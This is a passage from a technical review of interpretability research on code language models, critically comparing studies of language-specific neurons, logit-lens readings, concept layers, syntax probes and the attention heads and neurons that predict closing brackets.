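Removing random units was sometimes surprisingly harmful, and the harm was not proportional to the number removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing 2,290 random units, about one in 600, lowered the JavaScript score from 40.85% to 25.00%, while zeroing about twice as many (4,656) lowered it only to 37.20%. The simplest explanation is that a few units matter a great deal and the smaller set happened to include some of them.

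If so, one random set is a poor baseline because its effect depends on the draw. Yin and colleagues report a single random score for each case. Drawing many random sets, as the study of audio models did, would give a range of scores.

Removing random units can also do more harm on other languages than removing the selected ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 71.34% to 51.83% on Go when 9,400 random units were removed, but only to 68.29% when the 9,400 Python units were removed. One reason could be that PLS, by design, leaves out units that matter to every language, while a random draw includes some of them. On Python, the random set caused two thirds of the loss that the selected set caused (22 points against 33). The Python units in that model are therefore more specific than the headline loss of 43% suggests, since removing them does little harm on other languages. But that figure also overstates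 their importance to Python, since removing the same number of random units causes most of the loss.

These concerns matter most for the large neuron sets, such as those for Python. They don't undermine the Go result in Llama 3.1 8B, where the random control barely changed.

### Training only the selected units

Yin and colleagues then tried using the units to guide further training. Further training on one language often makes a model worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. LoRA, a common method, reduces the computing resources needed for such training by freezing the original weights and training small add-on matrices. Yin and colleagues instead trained only the weights connected to the units specific to the target language, and compared the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B on a separate benchmark, McEval.

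They must have trained only the weights belonging to individual units, although they describe unfreezing whole modules that contain selected units, such as a layer's gate matrix. One gate matrix makes up 0.73% of this model's weights, but the largest share they report training is 0.48%, for Python. For all five languages, the reported shares come to roughly 8,200 weights per selected unit, or two vectors of the model's width.

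| Tuned on | Method | Weights trained | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original model | none | 36% | 48% | 38% |
| Python | LoRA | 0.53% | 42% | 34% | 34% |
| Python | Selected units | 0.48% | 46% | 38% | 36% |
| JavaScript | LoRA | 0.53% | 32% | 42% | 52% |
| JavaScript | Selected units | 0.12% | 38% | 40% | 44% |

Training the selected units worked better than LoRA on Python and worse on JavaScript. Its clearer advantage was that it caused less forgetting of the other languages. Averaged over the five target languages, scores on the other languages fell by 2.6% of their original value, compared with 7.0% with LoRA. When the target was C++, they fell by 5.4%, compared with 16.4% with LoRA.

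All the scores are even percentages, as they would be with 50 problems per language, so the lead of 46% over 42% on Python is two problems. LoRA training on Go gave a Python score of 44%, higher than LoRA training on Python did, which suggests how noisy the scores are. Yin and colleagues used a single random seed throughout.

The model may forget less simply because fewer weights are trained. For JavaScript, the method trained less than a quarter as many weights as LoRA did, and the model learned less and forgot less. For Python, the two methods trained similar numbers of weights, and the model forgot two fewer problems in Go and one fewer in JavaScript than it did with LoRA. The comparison lacks a run that trains the same number of randomly chosen units. If the model learned as much and forgot as little in that run, only the number of units would matter, not which ones were chosen.

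### Why LAPE worked in one study and failed in the other

Yin and colleagues developed PLS because LAPE had worked poorly for them. They used LAPE to select between 1,260 and 2,752 units per language in Llama 3.1 8B, where Kargaran and colleagues had found it mostly effective. Removing the Go units lowered the Go score from 34.76% to 33.86%. Removing the JavaScript units raised the JavaScript score from 40.85% to 47.06%, and removing the Python units lowered the JavaScript score by 15 points and the Python score by 4.

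With 164 problems, each is worth 0.61 points, so several of these changes amount to only a few problems. The 15-point loss is too large to dismiss as noise, but removing 2,290 random units lowered the JavaScript score by 16 points, so the LAPE units behaved much like random ones in this test. The scores before removal correspond to whole numbers of problems, but the scores after removing LAPE units do not. For example, 42.77% of 164 is 70.1 problems. Yin and colleagues may have computed those scores differently, perhaps by averaging over several runs.

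Perplexity and pass rates can easily disagree, because perplexity averages over every token of real files, including comments and names, while one bad token can make a program fail. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, and the model's probability of writing an acceptable one falls from 99.5% to 98% at each position. Its chance of finishing without a fatal error falls from 61% to 13%, but its perplexity rises by only about 1.5%. Conversely, a model that becomes less certain about how Go programmers phrase comments will have a higher perplexity on Go files but may pass as many tests.

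Both groups could be right about what they measured. LAPE units may help the model predict the typical text of a language without being needed for writing a working program in it. PLS also had an advantage in the test that Yin and colleagues chose, because a unit's PLS score estimates how much the loss changes when that unit is set to zero. Zeroing high-scoring units did more damage, which shows that the estimate works but not that these units hold more knowledge of the language than the LAPE units do.

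The two groups' LAPE results agree for Java. Kargaran and colleagues could not find LAPE neurons whose removal mainly hurt Java, and when Yin and colleagues removed their LAPE units for Java, the Java score rose slightly. Removing units selected with PLS cut the Java score by 44%, so LAPE may have missed Java-specific units that do exist. But the PLS units came from a different set of candidates, which may matter as much as the choice between LAPE and PLS.

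### What counts as a neuron

Kargaran and colleagues count each hidden unit of a feed-forward layer as a neuron. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of these in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. Yin and colleagues put the model's total at about 1.5 million, but they also give 12,087 units as 0.882% of the total, which would make it about 1.37 million, almost three times the number of feed-forward neurons.

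The extra units must come from somewhere else, and Yin and colleagues mention that they zeroed units in both attention and feed-forward modules. Their definition of the score leaves open which ones. One reading fits the numbers closely. Each layer has seven weight matrices, and one can count every entry of every matrix's output as a unit:

| Matrix | Output entries per layer |
|---|---|
| Attention, query | 4,096 |
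| Attention, key | 1,024 |
| Attention, value | 1,024 |
| Attention, output | 4,096 |
| Feed-forward, gate | 14,336 |
| Feed-forward, input | 14,336 |
| Feed-forward, output | 4,096 |

The sum is 43,008 per layer, or 1,376,256 for the model, within half a percent of the implied figure. The same count for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, gives 4.65 million, against the 4.6 million that the percentages imply. Tripling the number of feed-forward neurons, which works for the first model, would not work here, because 4.65 million is only 2.6 times that number. I think the sum is probably what they counted, although the small differences remain unexplained.

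If so, the units are of different kinds. A feed-forward neuron appears twice, once through its gate and once through its ungated input, and zeroing either silences it. An entry of the feed-forward output is one coordinate of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, not a neuron, and zeroing it removes what all 14,336 neurons contribute to that coordinate. Zeroing an entry of a query vector can shift an attention head's weights to other tokens without silencing the head.

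This could account for some of the damage from random removal. About one unit in five would be a coordinate of a layer's output, so 2,290 random units would include roughly 440 such coordinates, or about seven in the output of each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. Removing a whole coordinate is likely to disturb the model more than removing a single neuron.

It may also explain part of LAPE's failure. LAPE counts a unit as active when its value is above zero. This makes sense for a gate but not for an entry of a query vector or a layer's output, where −3 can matter as much as +3. The percentages in the LAPE test imply the same total of 1.37 million, so Yin and colleagues may have applied the score to many units it was not designed for. Kargaran and colleagues applied it only to gates.

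Neither study shows how much of a model's knowledge of a programming language is in feed-forward layers. Kargaran and colleagues looked for language-specific neurons only there, so they could not have found any in attention. Yin and colleagues searched both places but report only one total per language, so their 315 Go units could be mostly feed-forward gates or mostly parts of attention queries. Under the count above, 76% of all units belong to feed-forward modules, so a random selection of 315 would include about 240 of them. To show that knowledge of Go is mainly in feed-forward layers, the Go set would have to include more than that, and removing those units would have to cause most of the damage to Go.

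## How the content changes from the first layer to the last

Neurons that serve only one programming language are mostly in the top layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and Haider and colleagues found keys for images and training losses near the top of CodeGen-Mono. Both results come from identifying neurons and noting their depth. Researchers have also tracked a single quantity from the first layer to the last, such as the token a layer favours or the accuracy of a syntax probe. The conclusions they can draw depend on whether they read a feed-forward layer's own output or the whole residual stream.

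### A layer's own output and the running total

The residual stream after block 20 is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of 20 attention layers and 20 feed-forward layers. The logit lens decodes this running total. A researcher can instead multiply one layer's output by the unembedding matrix, which shows how that layer alone changes the scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direct logit attribution. It works because the final scores are a sum over the layers, apart from the last normalization.

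The two readings can give different answers. Suppose these are the scores for two tokens after `np.`, with made-up numbers:

| | `array` | `zeros` |
|---|---|---|
| Running total before the layer | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Added by the feed-forward layer | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Running total after the layer | 6.0 | 4.5 |

The logit lens shows `array` both before and after the layer. The layer's own top token is `zeros`, although it also raises the score of `array`.

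### Which layers agree with the final prediction

Haider and colleagues describe their experiment as using the feed-forward layer's own output, though in their introduction they mention only "the output of each layer". They multiplied this vector by the output matrix, took the highest-scoring token, and checked whether it matched the model's final prediction. They did this at every layer, for every prefix of every line in their Python, Go and Java files.

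In CodeGen-Mono, the first 15 of 32 layers almost never agreed with the final prediction. Agreement appeared briefly at layer 16, disappeared until layer 20, grew slowly until layer 28 or 29, and then rose sharply. In PolyCoder, the early layers agreed with the final prediction some of the time in all three languages, up to about layer 5 on Python and layer 7 on Go. Agreement then fell without reaching zero, and rose steeply after layer 25.

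Haider and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since CodeGen-Mono finished its training on Python alone and PolyCoder learned 12 languages. Two models are too few to confirm this. The early bump might also come from layers whose output favours a common token such as `.` or `(` almost regardless of the input. Such a layer would agree with the model every time the model predicted that token. Comparing each layer with a rule that always picks the most common token would show how much of the bump this explains.

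The paper calls the early layers "thinking" layers because they seem to process the input without contributing directly to the output, but the measurement doesn't show this. A layer can disagree because it does useful work that the output matrix can't read, because it does nothing, or because it raises the right token's score slightly less than another token's, as in the table. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, warns that logit lens readings can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, because training never prepares intermediate vectors for the final output matrix. Its analysis therefore covers only the last ten layers and treats the readings as signs of what can be decoded, not of what causes the output.

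The high agreement near the top is also ambiguous. A late layer whose output favours `array` may have made it the top prediction, or may have added to a lead that earlier layers built. Removing one layer at a time and counting the changed predictions would tell these cases apart.

### Short prefixes and long ones

Haider and colleagues then sorted the same comparisons by prefix length, which ran up to 89 tokens for CodeGen-Mono and 188 for PolyCoder. When the prefix was only a few tokens long, even the earliest layers sometimes agreed with the final prediction. With longer prefixes in CodeGen-Mono, only layers after layer 18 did. PolyCoder showed the same trend, except that its bump in agreement around layers 4 to 6 appeared at every prefix length.

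Their explanation is that early layers can complete keywords and common word sequences, while a long context requires an understanding of meaning that only later layers have. That is possible, but there is a simpler difference between the two cases. With a one-token prefix, attention has no other tokens to read, so the vector at that position contains all the available information from the start. With 50 tokens of context, the model must first move information to the last position, which takes layers whether the information is about meaning or spelling.

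Most Python lines in this collection are far shorter than 80 tokens, so a prefix of that length must come from an unusual line, perhaps one with a long list of numbers or a long string. The cells for long prefixes are therefore based on few, unusual examples. A fairer test would predict the same token several times, each time with more of the preceding code.

The paper describes the early layers as accurate on short contexts, but it measured accuracy against the model's own prediction, not the token the programmer wrote. An early layer that matches a wrong prediction therefore counts as accurate.

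### Keywords from languages not in the prompt

Kargaran and colleagues applied the logit lens to the residual stream while CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translated code between programming languages. They used 581 snippets from GeeksforGeeks, a site with worked programming problems, each available in C++, Java, Python, C#, JavaScript, PHP and C. The prompt contained four short translations, such as Java's `String message = "";` becoming Python's `message = ""`, followed by the snippet to translate. After each prediction, they added the correct token to the text so that an early mistake would not affect later predictions.

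One study took the ten most likely tokens at every layer and checked them against lists of English words and of keywords and built-in names from 22 programming languages. In the first half of the layers, tokens on these lists had almost no probability. From about layer 15 of 32, the probabilities of English words, keywords and the correct next token all rose. English words and keywords were more likely at first, but the correct token later overtook them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct token became likely especially late, with a sharp increase in the last three layers. These averages combine keywords, closing brackets and names chosen by the programmer, which may become predictable at different depths.

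For example, when CodeLlama translated a Java `for` loop into Rust, which uses two dots (`..`) to define a range of numbers, the lens showed `interval`, `range`, `until` and `ten` in the intermediate layers. None of these is a keyword in Java or Rust, but `range` is a built-in name in Python and the others are English words or belong to other languages. Several of them describe what the two dots mean, so the model seems to have represented the idea of a range before the Rust syntax for it.

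The method follows *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), which found that Llama models asked for a Chinese word often favour its English equivalent in the middle layers. That study compared each Chinese word with its own English translation, and left out words whose beginning would make the two hard to tell apart. Many code keywords have no direct equivalent in other languages, so Kargaran and colleagues counted any English word as English. Thousands of words could therefore match, while only one token was correct. Without a comparison to random tokens, English's lead over the correct token could partly reflect the number of English words counted. The same problem affects the comparison between programming languages, because C++ and C#, whose keywords appeared most after those of the output language, have some of the largest keyword lists.

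They chose the plain logit lens because the tuned lens, which learns to predict the final token, might have shown `..` too early and hidden the intermediate predictions.

### Matching programs across languages

The same paper also asked how similarly the models represent the same program in different languages. Kargaran and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all tokens of a snippet, giving later positions more weight, and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They then computed a score called MEXA:

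MEXA = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[cᵢᵢ > max over j ≠ i of {cᵢⱼ, cⱼᵢ}]

Here cᵢⱼ is the similarity between program i in one language and program j in the other, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A program scores a point only if its two versions are more similar to each other than either is to any other program in the opposite language. With three programs, the similarities might be:

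| | Python A | Python B | Python C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Java B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Java C | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Programs A and C each score a point, but program B doesn't, because Java B is closer to Python C (0.94) than to Python B (0.93). The MEXA score is therefore 2/3.

In both models the score rose through almost all the layers, dipping only near the first layer and at the very end, and averaged about 0.9 just before the last layer. C# matched the other languages best, followed closely by the rest of the C family and Java, and Python matched them least. But the GeeksforGeeks solutions to each problem share their structure and variable names, so the model could match them by a shared name, such as `fact` for the result. A high score therefore shows that the vectors identify the problem, but they may do so through its vocabulary.

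Kargaran and colleagues take C#'s high scores as a sign that it lies near the centre of the models' concept space. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) tested the idea of a central language on solutions to competition problems, using CodeLlama 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and StarEncoder, a much smaller model. The researchers fitted a rotation from each language's vectors to those of a candidate go-between, and measured how well solutions to the same problem could be matched there. For matching code across programming languages, six candidates led by PHP and C++ did about equally well, and C# came ninth of 11. For matching English problem descriptions to code, Ruby and Python did best. Since the researchers imposed the rotations, the test does not show that the models themselves use these languages as go-betweens.

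### The same function with its names scrambled

Yin and colleagues also looked for layers where the form of a program matters least. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* they replaced every name the programmer had chosen in functions from HumanEval-X with a random string of two to seven characters. They left keywords and library names unchanged, and kept only functions that still passed their tests. They ran the original and renamed versions through the model, averaged the vectors of all tokens after each layer, and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages. In a second test they compared solutions to the same problem in two programming languages.

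In Llama-3.1-8B, similarity was highest in layers 8 to 15 in both tests. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it stayed high across layers 31 to 43 of 64. Yin and colleagues call these concept layers and conclude that they represent what the code does, largely independent of how it is written.

Kargaran and colleagues had studied the same Llama model and found its best cross-language matching at the top of the model. MEXA and average similarity can diverge because only MEXA depends on a comparison with other programs. Suppose that in a middle layer two versions of a program have a similarity of 0.95, but one of them has a similarity of 0.96 to an unrelated program. In a late layer, the two versions have a similarity of 0.70, and the nearest unrelated program is at 0.50. Average similarity falls, while the MEXA score rises from 0 to 1.

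### How similar unrelated programs look

In the example, unrelated programs have a similarity of 0.96, and real models give similar figures. Diera and colleagues paired code samples at random and found an average similarity of 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama 7B, depending on the layer, and of 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Vectors in these models share a large common component, which researchers call anisotropy. Two programs with the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), for instance, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

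Yin and colleagues describe no such subtraction and no comparison with unrelated pairs, so a layer could look like a concept layer just because it represents all code similarly. Including a baseline could also strengthen their result. In CodeLlama, random pairs were least similar around the middle layers. If Llama-3.1-8B behaves the same way, high similarity in those layers is stronger evidence of a concept layer than the same similarity elsewhere.

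Averaging over tokens creates other problems. Scrambling the names leaves every keyword, operator, bracket and library call in place, so the original and scrambled code share most of their tokens and would look similar even if compared only by token counts. A random string may also split into more tokens than the name it replaced, which gives it more weight in the average. Code length also matters when comparing languages. In Diera and colleagues' data, the average solution has 279 characters in Python and 1,705 in Rust, and pairs of languages with a larger difference in length had less similar vectors. The rank correlation was as high as 0.47 in CodeLlama and 0.49 in the Qwen model.

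Diera and colleagues corrected for both problems by subtracting the average vector and comparing only code of 200 to 800 characters. They then measured how much more similar two solutions to the same problem were than two random solutions. The difference was positive and largest at middle to late depth, between the peaks that Yin and colleagues and Kargaran and colleagues found. So even with better controls, there is evidence that middle layers represent the problem partly independently of the language, though the exact range of layers may differ.

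These layers still encode the programming language, however. Diera and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the language from the same averaged vectors, and it was almost perfect at nearly every depth in all three models. A second probe, which predicted the kind of problem a program solves, worked best at 50% to 60% of the depth in CodeLlama and the Qwen model. The middle layers therefore represent a program's meaning in a form that several languages share, while also clearly encoding which language it is written in.

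### Syntax fades and returns

Yin and colleagues' remaining test covers syntax. They parsed each program into its abstract syntax tree (AST), in which every construct is a node, and labeled each token with the type of its node, such as a function definition, a `for` statement or an arithmetic operation. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression to predict this label from the residual stream at the token, and measured its accuracy on unseen examples.

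The accuracy followed a U-shaped curve. It was highest in the first layers, fell to its lowest point near layer 9 in the Llama model and layer 36 in the Qwen model, and then recovered. Both low points fall within the band where similarity was high. Yin and colleagues explain the curve as early parsing, then abstraction, then a return to syntax because the model has to produce valid code.

A probe can predict syntax labels accurately from the first layers even if the model has not parsed the code. In these layers, the vector at a token still mostly encodes which token it is, and for many tokens that determines the label. The word `for` nearly always belongs to a loop, and `*` to arithmetic, so a probe could do well by learning each token's usual node type. As attention adds information from the rest of the file, the token's identity may become harder to read, and the probe would get worse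 even if the model's representation of syntax was improving.

A linear probe limits this problem less than Yin and colleagues suggest, because a token's identity is easy to read linearly. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how code models reason, points to a standard check for probes called the control task. Researchers train the probe on labels unrelated to the model's knowledge, such as a random node type for each word in the vocabulary, and measure how well it learns them. If the probe did almost as well on random types as on real ones in layer 1, the start of the U would reflect token identity. Testing the probe only on ambiguous tokens, such as variable names and parentheses, would reveal more about syntax.

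The rise at the top needs a separate explanation, because the probe predicts the current token's node type while the model is preparing to predict the next token. Neighbouring tokens often belong to the same construct, so preparing for the next token could make the current label easier to read again. Yin and colleagues could test this by training the probe on the next token's node type. If their explanation is right, the probe's accuracy should rise toward the top without a similar peak at the start.

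### Finding programs that do the same thing

Yin and colleagues also used the middle layers to detect code clones, which supports their claim better than the similarity curves do. Their benchmark contains pairs of fragments that may do the same thing despite having different code. For each layer, they computed the cosine similarity of the two fragments' averaged vectors and called the pair a clone if the similarity exceeded a threshold tuned on separate pairs. A layer that represents all code similarly would fail this test because it could not distinguish clones from unrelated pairs.

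| | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (64 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity highest | 8–15 (25–47% of the depth) | 31–43 (48–67%) |
| Syntax probe least accurate | about 9 (28%) | about 36 (56%) |
| Clone detection best | 9 (28%) | 38 (59%) |
| Best F1 from one layer's vectors | 0.823 | about 0.86 |
| F1 when asking the model directly | 0.684 | 0.768 |

In each model, the best layer for clones lies inside the concept band, close to where the syntax probe does worst. This would be unlikely to happen in both models if the bands were pure artefacts. But the two bands hardly overlap as a share of model depth. The "middle layers" are the second quarter of the smaller model and mostly the third quarter of the larger one, so the result gives no fixed depth to use for other models.

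The comparison between layers, in which the middle ones scored highest, is better evidence about depth than the vectors' lead over prompting. Yin and colleagues used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so asking one whether two fragments are equivalent is a weak method. If half of the pairs were clones, calling every pair a clone would score 0.67, almost as much as the prompted Llama. The vectors also had the advantage of a tuned threshold, which the prompt lacked.

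The Llama result also bears on the "thinking layers". When Kargaran and colleagues applied the logit lens to this model, keywords and the right token had almost no probability in the first half of its layers. Yet layer 9 held the best information about what a program does, so a layer's vector can contain useful information even when the lens shows almost nothing.

### Semantics high, or semantics in the middle

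Haider and colleagues concluded that lower layers capture syntax and higher layers capture meaning. Researchers commonly report a similar order for human language, and *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) partly confirms it. The U-shaped curve seems to contradict this order because syntax returns in the top layers, but both results can hold because they describe different things.

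The two findings agree in the lower layers, since most of the early keys respond to particular words, and Yin and colleagues' probe may have predicted node types from the words. Both are consistent with early layers mostly processing the identity of nearby tokens.

In the higher layers, a key's triggers show which inputs activate it, while the probe reads the sum of everything written to the residual stream so far. PolyCoder's loop key could be called semantic because it responds to both `for` and `while`, but the neuron might still add something grammatical to the residual stream, such as a higher score for an opening parenthesis. Many such neurons could make syntax readable to the probe again, even if each responds to something abstract. The grammatical-looking keys near the top of PolyCoder fit the rising end of the U at least as well as they fit the claim that higher layers store semantics.

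The upturn may not occur in every kind of model. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) grouped token vectors into clusters and checked how well the clusters matched syntactic categories. The match was best in the early and middle layers and then stayed level or declined slightly. One of the models was CodeBERT, which learned to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides and so doesn't have to prepare the next token. This pattern would fit Yin and colleagues' explanation of the upturn, but it could also come from using clusters instead of probes. None of these studies applied both trigger examples and layer-wise probes to the same model, which would be the direct way to reconcile their results.

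### Concept layers and feed-forward weights

Yin and colleagues describe concept layers as feed-forward layers, and cite earlier work that treats feed-forward layers as the memory of a language model. But the vectors they compared are the hidden states after each whole transformer layer. After layer 9, counting from 1, such a vector is

z₉ = e + Attn₁ + FF₁ + Attn₂ + FF₂ + … + Attn₉ + FF₉

where e is the token's starting vector and the other terms are what each attention and feed-forward layer added. If z₉ represents an algorithm in a form that Java and Python share, any of these 19 terms, or several together, could be responsible. The attention heads that North and colleagues found, which carry a variable's declared type to its later uses in several languages, supply information of this sort without any feed-forward storage. Layer 9 itself need not have contributed either. If it added nothing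 at all, z₉ would equal z₈ and would score just as well.

Yin and colleagues' experiment on code summaries doesn't help separate the terms. They trained small add-on matrices in the concept layers and all layers above them, first on Python and Java and then on Ruby, for which they had little data. The Ruby summaries scored 16.15 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with a human-written text, compared with 14.66 when the add-ons covered a broad set of layers. This is modest evidence that the lower layers are better left unchanged. But the add-ons were in the attention modules, so the experiment didn't test the feed-forward weights.

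The logit-lens and MEXA results have the same limitation, because Kargaran and colleagues also read the residual stream. Haider and colleagues' agreement curves isolate the feed-forward output, but they measure only what a layer contributes directly to the choice of a token. They would miss a representation of an algorithm that later layers still have to turn into code.

Researchers could separate the terms by computing the clone-detection score from each layer's attention outputs and feed-forward outputs separately, to see which distinguish clones from unrelated pairs. They could then replace the feed-forward outputs in layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with their average values, do the same for attention, and compare how much each change lowers the score at layer 15. If replacing the feed-forward outputs caused most of the drop, the concept layers would depend on feed-forward computation.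 Showing that the feed-forward weights store the concepts would take further evidence, because the feed-forward neurons might only transform information that attention had gathered from the program.

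## Closing brackets: attention heads and feed-forward neurons compared

The AST probes showed that a layer's vector holds syntactic information, but not which component put it there. For closing brackets in Python, researchers have measured what individual attention heads and feed-forward neurons contribute to the answer.

The line `print(str(1` has two open brackets, and the simplest way to finish it is to close both. CodeLlama-7b has a single token for this, `))`, and others for one, three and four closing brackets. It could instead write `)` twice, but Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, observed that it always used the single token when it closed the line correctly. The model therefore has to determine the number of closing brackets in one prediction.

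### Splitting a logit difference

A token's logit is its score before the softmax. If z is the final residual stream after normalization and w_t is the part of the output matrix that belongs to token t, the logit is z·w_t. The logit difference compares the right token with a chosen wrong one:

LD = z·w_right − z·w_wrong = z·d, where d = w_right − w_wrong

After the softmax, the right token is e^LD times as likely as the wrong one, so a logit difference of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as likely.

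As in direct logit attribution, this difference splits into one term per layer, plus one for the token's starting vector e:

LD = (e·d + Attn₁·d + FF₁·d + Attn₂·d + FF₂·d + …) / s

Here s is the factor by which the normalization rescales the vector. It depends on the whole vector, but researchers usually fix it at its value in the run they are studying. The attention terms split further into heads, and the feed-forward terms into neurons.

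These invented numbers show the split for `print(str(1`, with `)` as the wrong token:

| Component | Added to `))` | Added to `)` | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Attention head A | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| Attention head B | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| All other heads | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Earlier feed-forward layers | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Later feed-forward layers | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
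| Total | 10.5 | 8.5 | +2.0 |

Attention contributes +2.5 in total to the logit difference, and the feed-forward layers contribute nothing. But the feed-forward layers raise the logits of both bracket tokens by 5 points, which may be why a bracket scores higher than a comma or another digit. The logit difference doesn't show this because it only measures what separates the two tokens. With `)` as the wrong token, it measures how the model determines the number of closing brackets, but not how it predicts that a bracket comes next.

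### Two heads in CodeLlama-7b

Miller and colleagues wrote 168 prompts, each with a comment such as `#print a string 12` and an unfinished line that nests calls to `str`, `list` or `set` inside `print`. Without the comment, the model could reasonably have added more digits to the number. The lines had 2 to 12 open brackets, and when there were too many for one token to close, the prompt already contained the first closing brackets. Each comparison set the correct token against a wrong one with one bracket too few.

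| Brackets in the right token | Prompts | Wrong token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 56 | `)` | 100% |
| Three | 84 | `))` | 76.2% |
| Four | 28 | `)))` | 100% |

The dip in the three-bracket group probably has little to do with the number three. All 20 failures were on lines with nine to eleven opening brackets, and no prompt in the four-bracket group had more than eight.

For two brackets, the right token was among the logit lens's ten most likely tokens from layer 18 on and ranked first from layer 25 on (medians, with 32 layers numbered from 0). For three and four brackets, the right token ranked first only in the final layers.

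Miller and colleagues split the logit difference by layer type. For every bracket count, the five largest positive contributions included both attention and feed-forward layers. Attention contributed at least as much as the feed-forward layers, and its lead was clearest for three and four brackets. The largest negative contributions for two and three brackets came from feed-forward layers. On two-bracket prompts with `str`, for example, attention helped most at layers 27 and 30, while the feed-forward layers helped at layers 22 and 27 and hurt at layers 28 and 30.

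A few heads account for most of the attention share. Head 0 of layer 30 (L30H0) favoured the correct count in all three groups. L27H24 favoured two brackets regardless of how many the line needed, so it helped on the two-bracket prompts and hurt on the others. The score on four-bracket prompts compares `))))` with `)))`, so a head that raised only `))` would score zero. L27H24 scored negative there, so it must also raise `)))` more than `))))`.

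Miller and colleagues conclude that both heads track the brackets correctly, but that L27H24 then associates the wrong token with what it has tracked. They base this on the attention patterns, which they describe inconsistently. In the text, they write that the heads attend to function names whose brackets are already closed, but in the caption beside their examples, they write that the heads attend to the innermost open call. Either way, an attention pattern shows which positions a head reads from, but not what information it takes from them. L27H24 might carry no count and simply add a fixed preference for `))` whenever it finds an open call.

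The measurement also covers only what a component adds directly to the final scores. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, describes late heads in a Gemma model that contributed nothing directly to the wrong answer. Ablating them still changed the model's preference for that answer, because they acted through later feed-forward layers. The measurement would likewise miss a head in CodeLlama that supplies a count to a feed-forward layer, and would attribute the head's effect to that layer.

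Negative contributions are also hard to interpret. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's additions in five of the seven open models studied. The negative feed-forward contribution at layer 30 of CodeLlama comes right after a strong positive one from attention, so it could be a correction of this sort rather than a sign that the feed-forward layer has the wrong count.

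### Reliable components in seven models

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, extended the comparison to seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. It used simpler prompts, which print a three-digit number through zero to three nested calls of `str`, so the right answer was one, two, three or four closing brackets. All seven models scored at or near 100% on one and two brackets, but every GPT-2 model scored zero on four brackets.

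To rank heads and neurons, Rai and colleagues first computed the scores that each one added at the last position. They counted a component as right on a prompt if it scored the right bracket token at least as high as the other three. They took at least 70% accuracy on the prompts for two or more of the four counts as a sign of a "sound" mechanism. To save time, they considered only neurons whose value vectors rank at least one bracket token among the 50 highest or 50 lowest in the vocabulary.

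Requiring a component to pass for two counts rules out those that give the same answer whatever the input. A head that always favours `))`, for example, is right on every two-bracket prompt without counting anything. In CodeLlama, 27 heads and 852 neurons passed for exactly one count, and many of them may have a fixed preference of this kind.

| Model | Accuracy, three brackets | Accuracy, four brackets | Sound heads | Sound neurons |
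|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 1 of 144 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 2 of 384 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 4 of 720 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 4 of 1,200 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% | 2 of 1,024 | 5 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% | 7 of 1,024 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% | 4 of 1,024 | 2 |

That makes 24 heads and 17 neurons, so most of the sound components are heads, although neurons vastly outnumber heads overall. (For CodeLlama, the paper's own list of these components includes only four heads and five neurons.) The paper understates this imbalance by giving CodeLlama 131,072 neurons, which is 32 layers times the vector length of 4,096. But the model's feed-forward layers are 11,008 wide, which makes 352,256 neurons, and the paper itself mentions a neuron numbered 9,695, too high for a layer of 4,096. In CodeLlama, about one head in 150 is sound, compared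 with one neuron in 59,000.

The best component is again L30H0 in CodeLlama, which was right on almost 100% of the prompts for all four counts, while the whole model averaged 96%. Rai and colleagues infer that the model has a way to count but fails because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. However, the head had an easier test, since it only had to rank the right token above three others, while the model had to rank it above its whole vocabulary.

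Llama 2 and CodeLlama share some of these components, as expected, since CodeLlama is Llama 2 trained further on code. Neurons L19N11 and L20N3998 pass the test for one and four brackets in both models. Head L30H0 passes for two and three brackets in Llama 2 and for all four counts in CodeLlama, and accuracy on four brackets is 1% in Llama 2 and 87% in CodeLlama. Code training may therefore have improved an existing head, although the lists alone are not enough to show that this head caused the gain.

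### Why one neuron cannot handle four counts

Neuron L19N11 can raise the correct token for two different bracket counts. Its value vector ranks `)` among the ten lowest tokens in the vocabulary and both `)))` and `))))` among the 50 highest. On one-bracket prompts, its response averaged −1.04, so it subtracted the value vector and raised `)`. On four-bracket prompts, its response averaged 1.29, which raised both `))))` and the incorrect `)))`.

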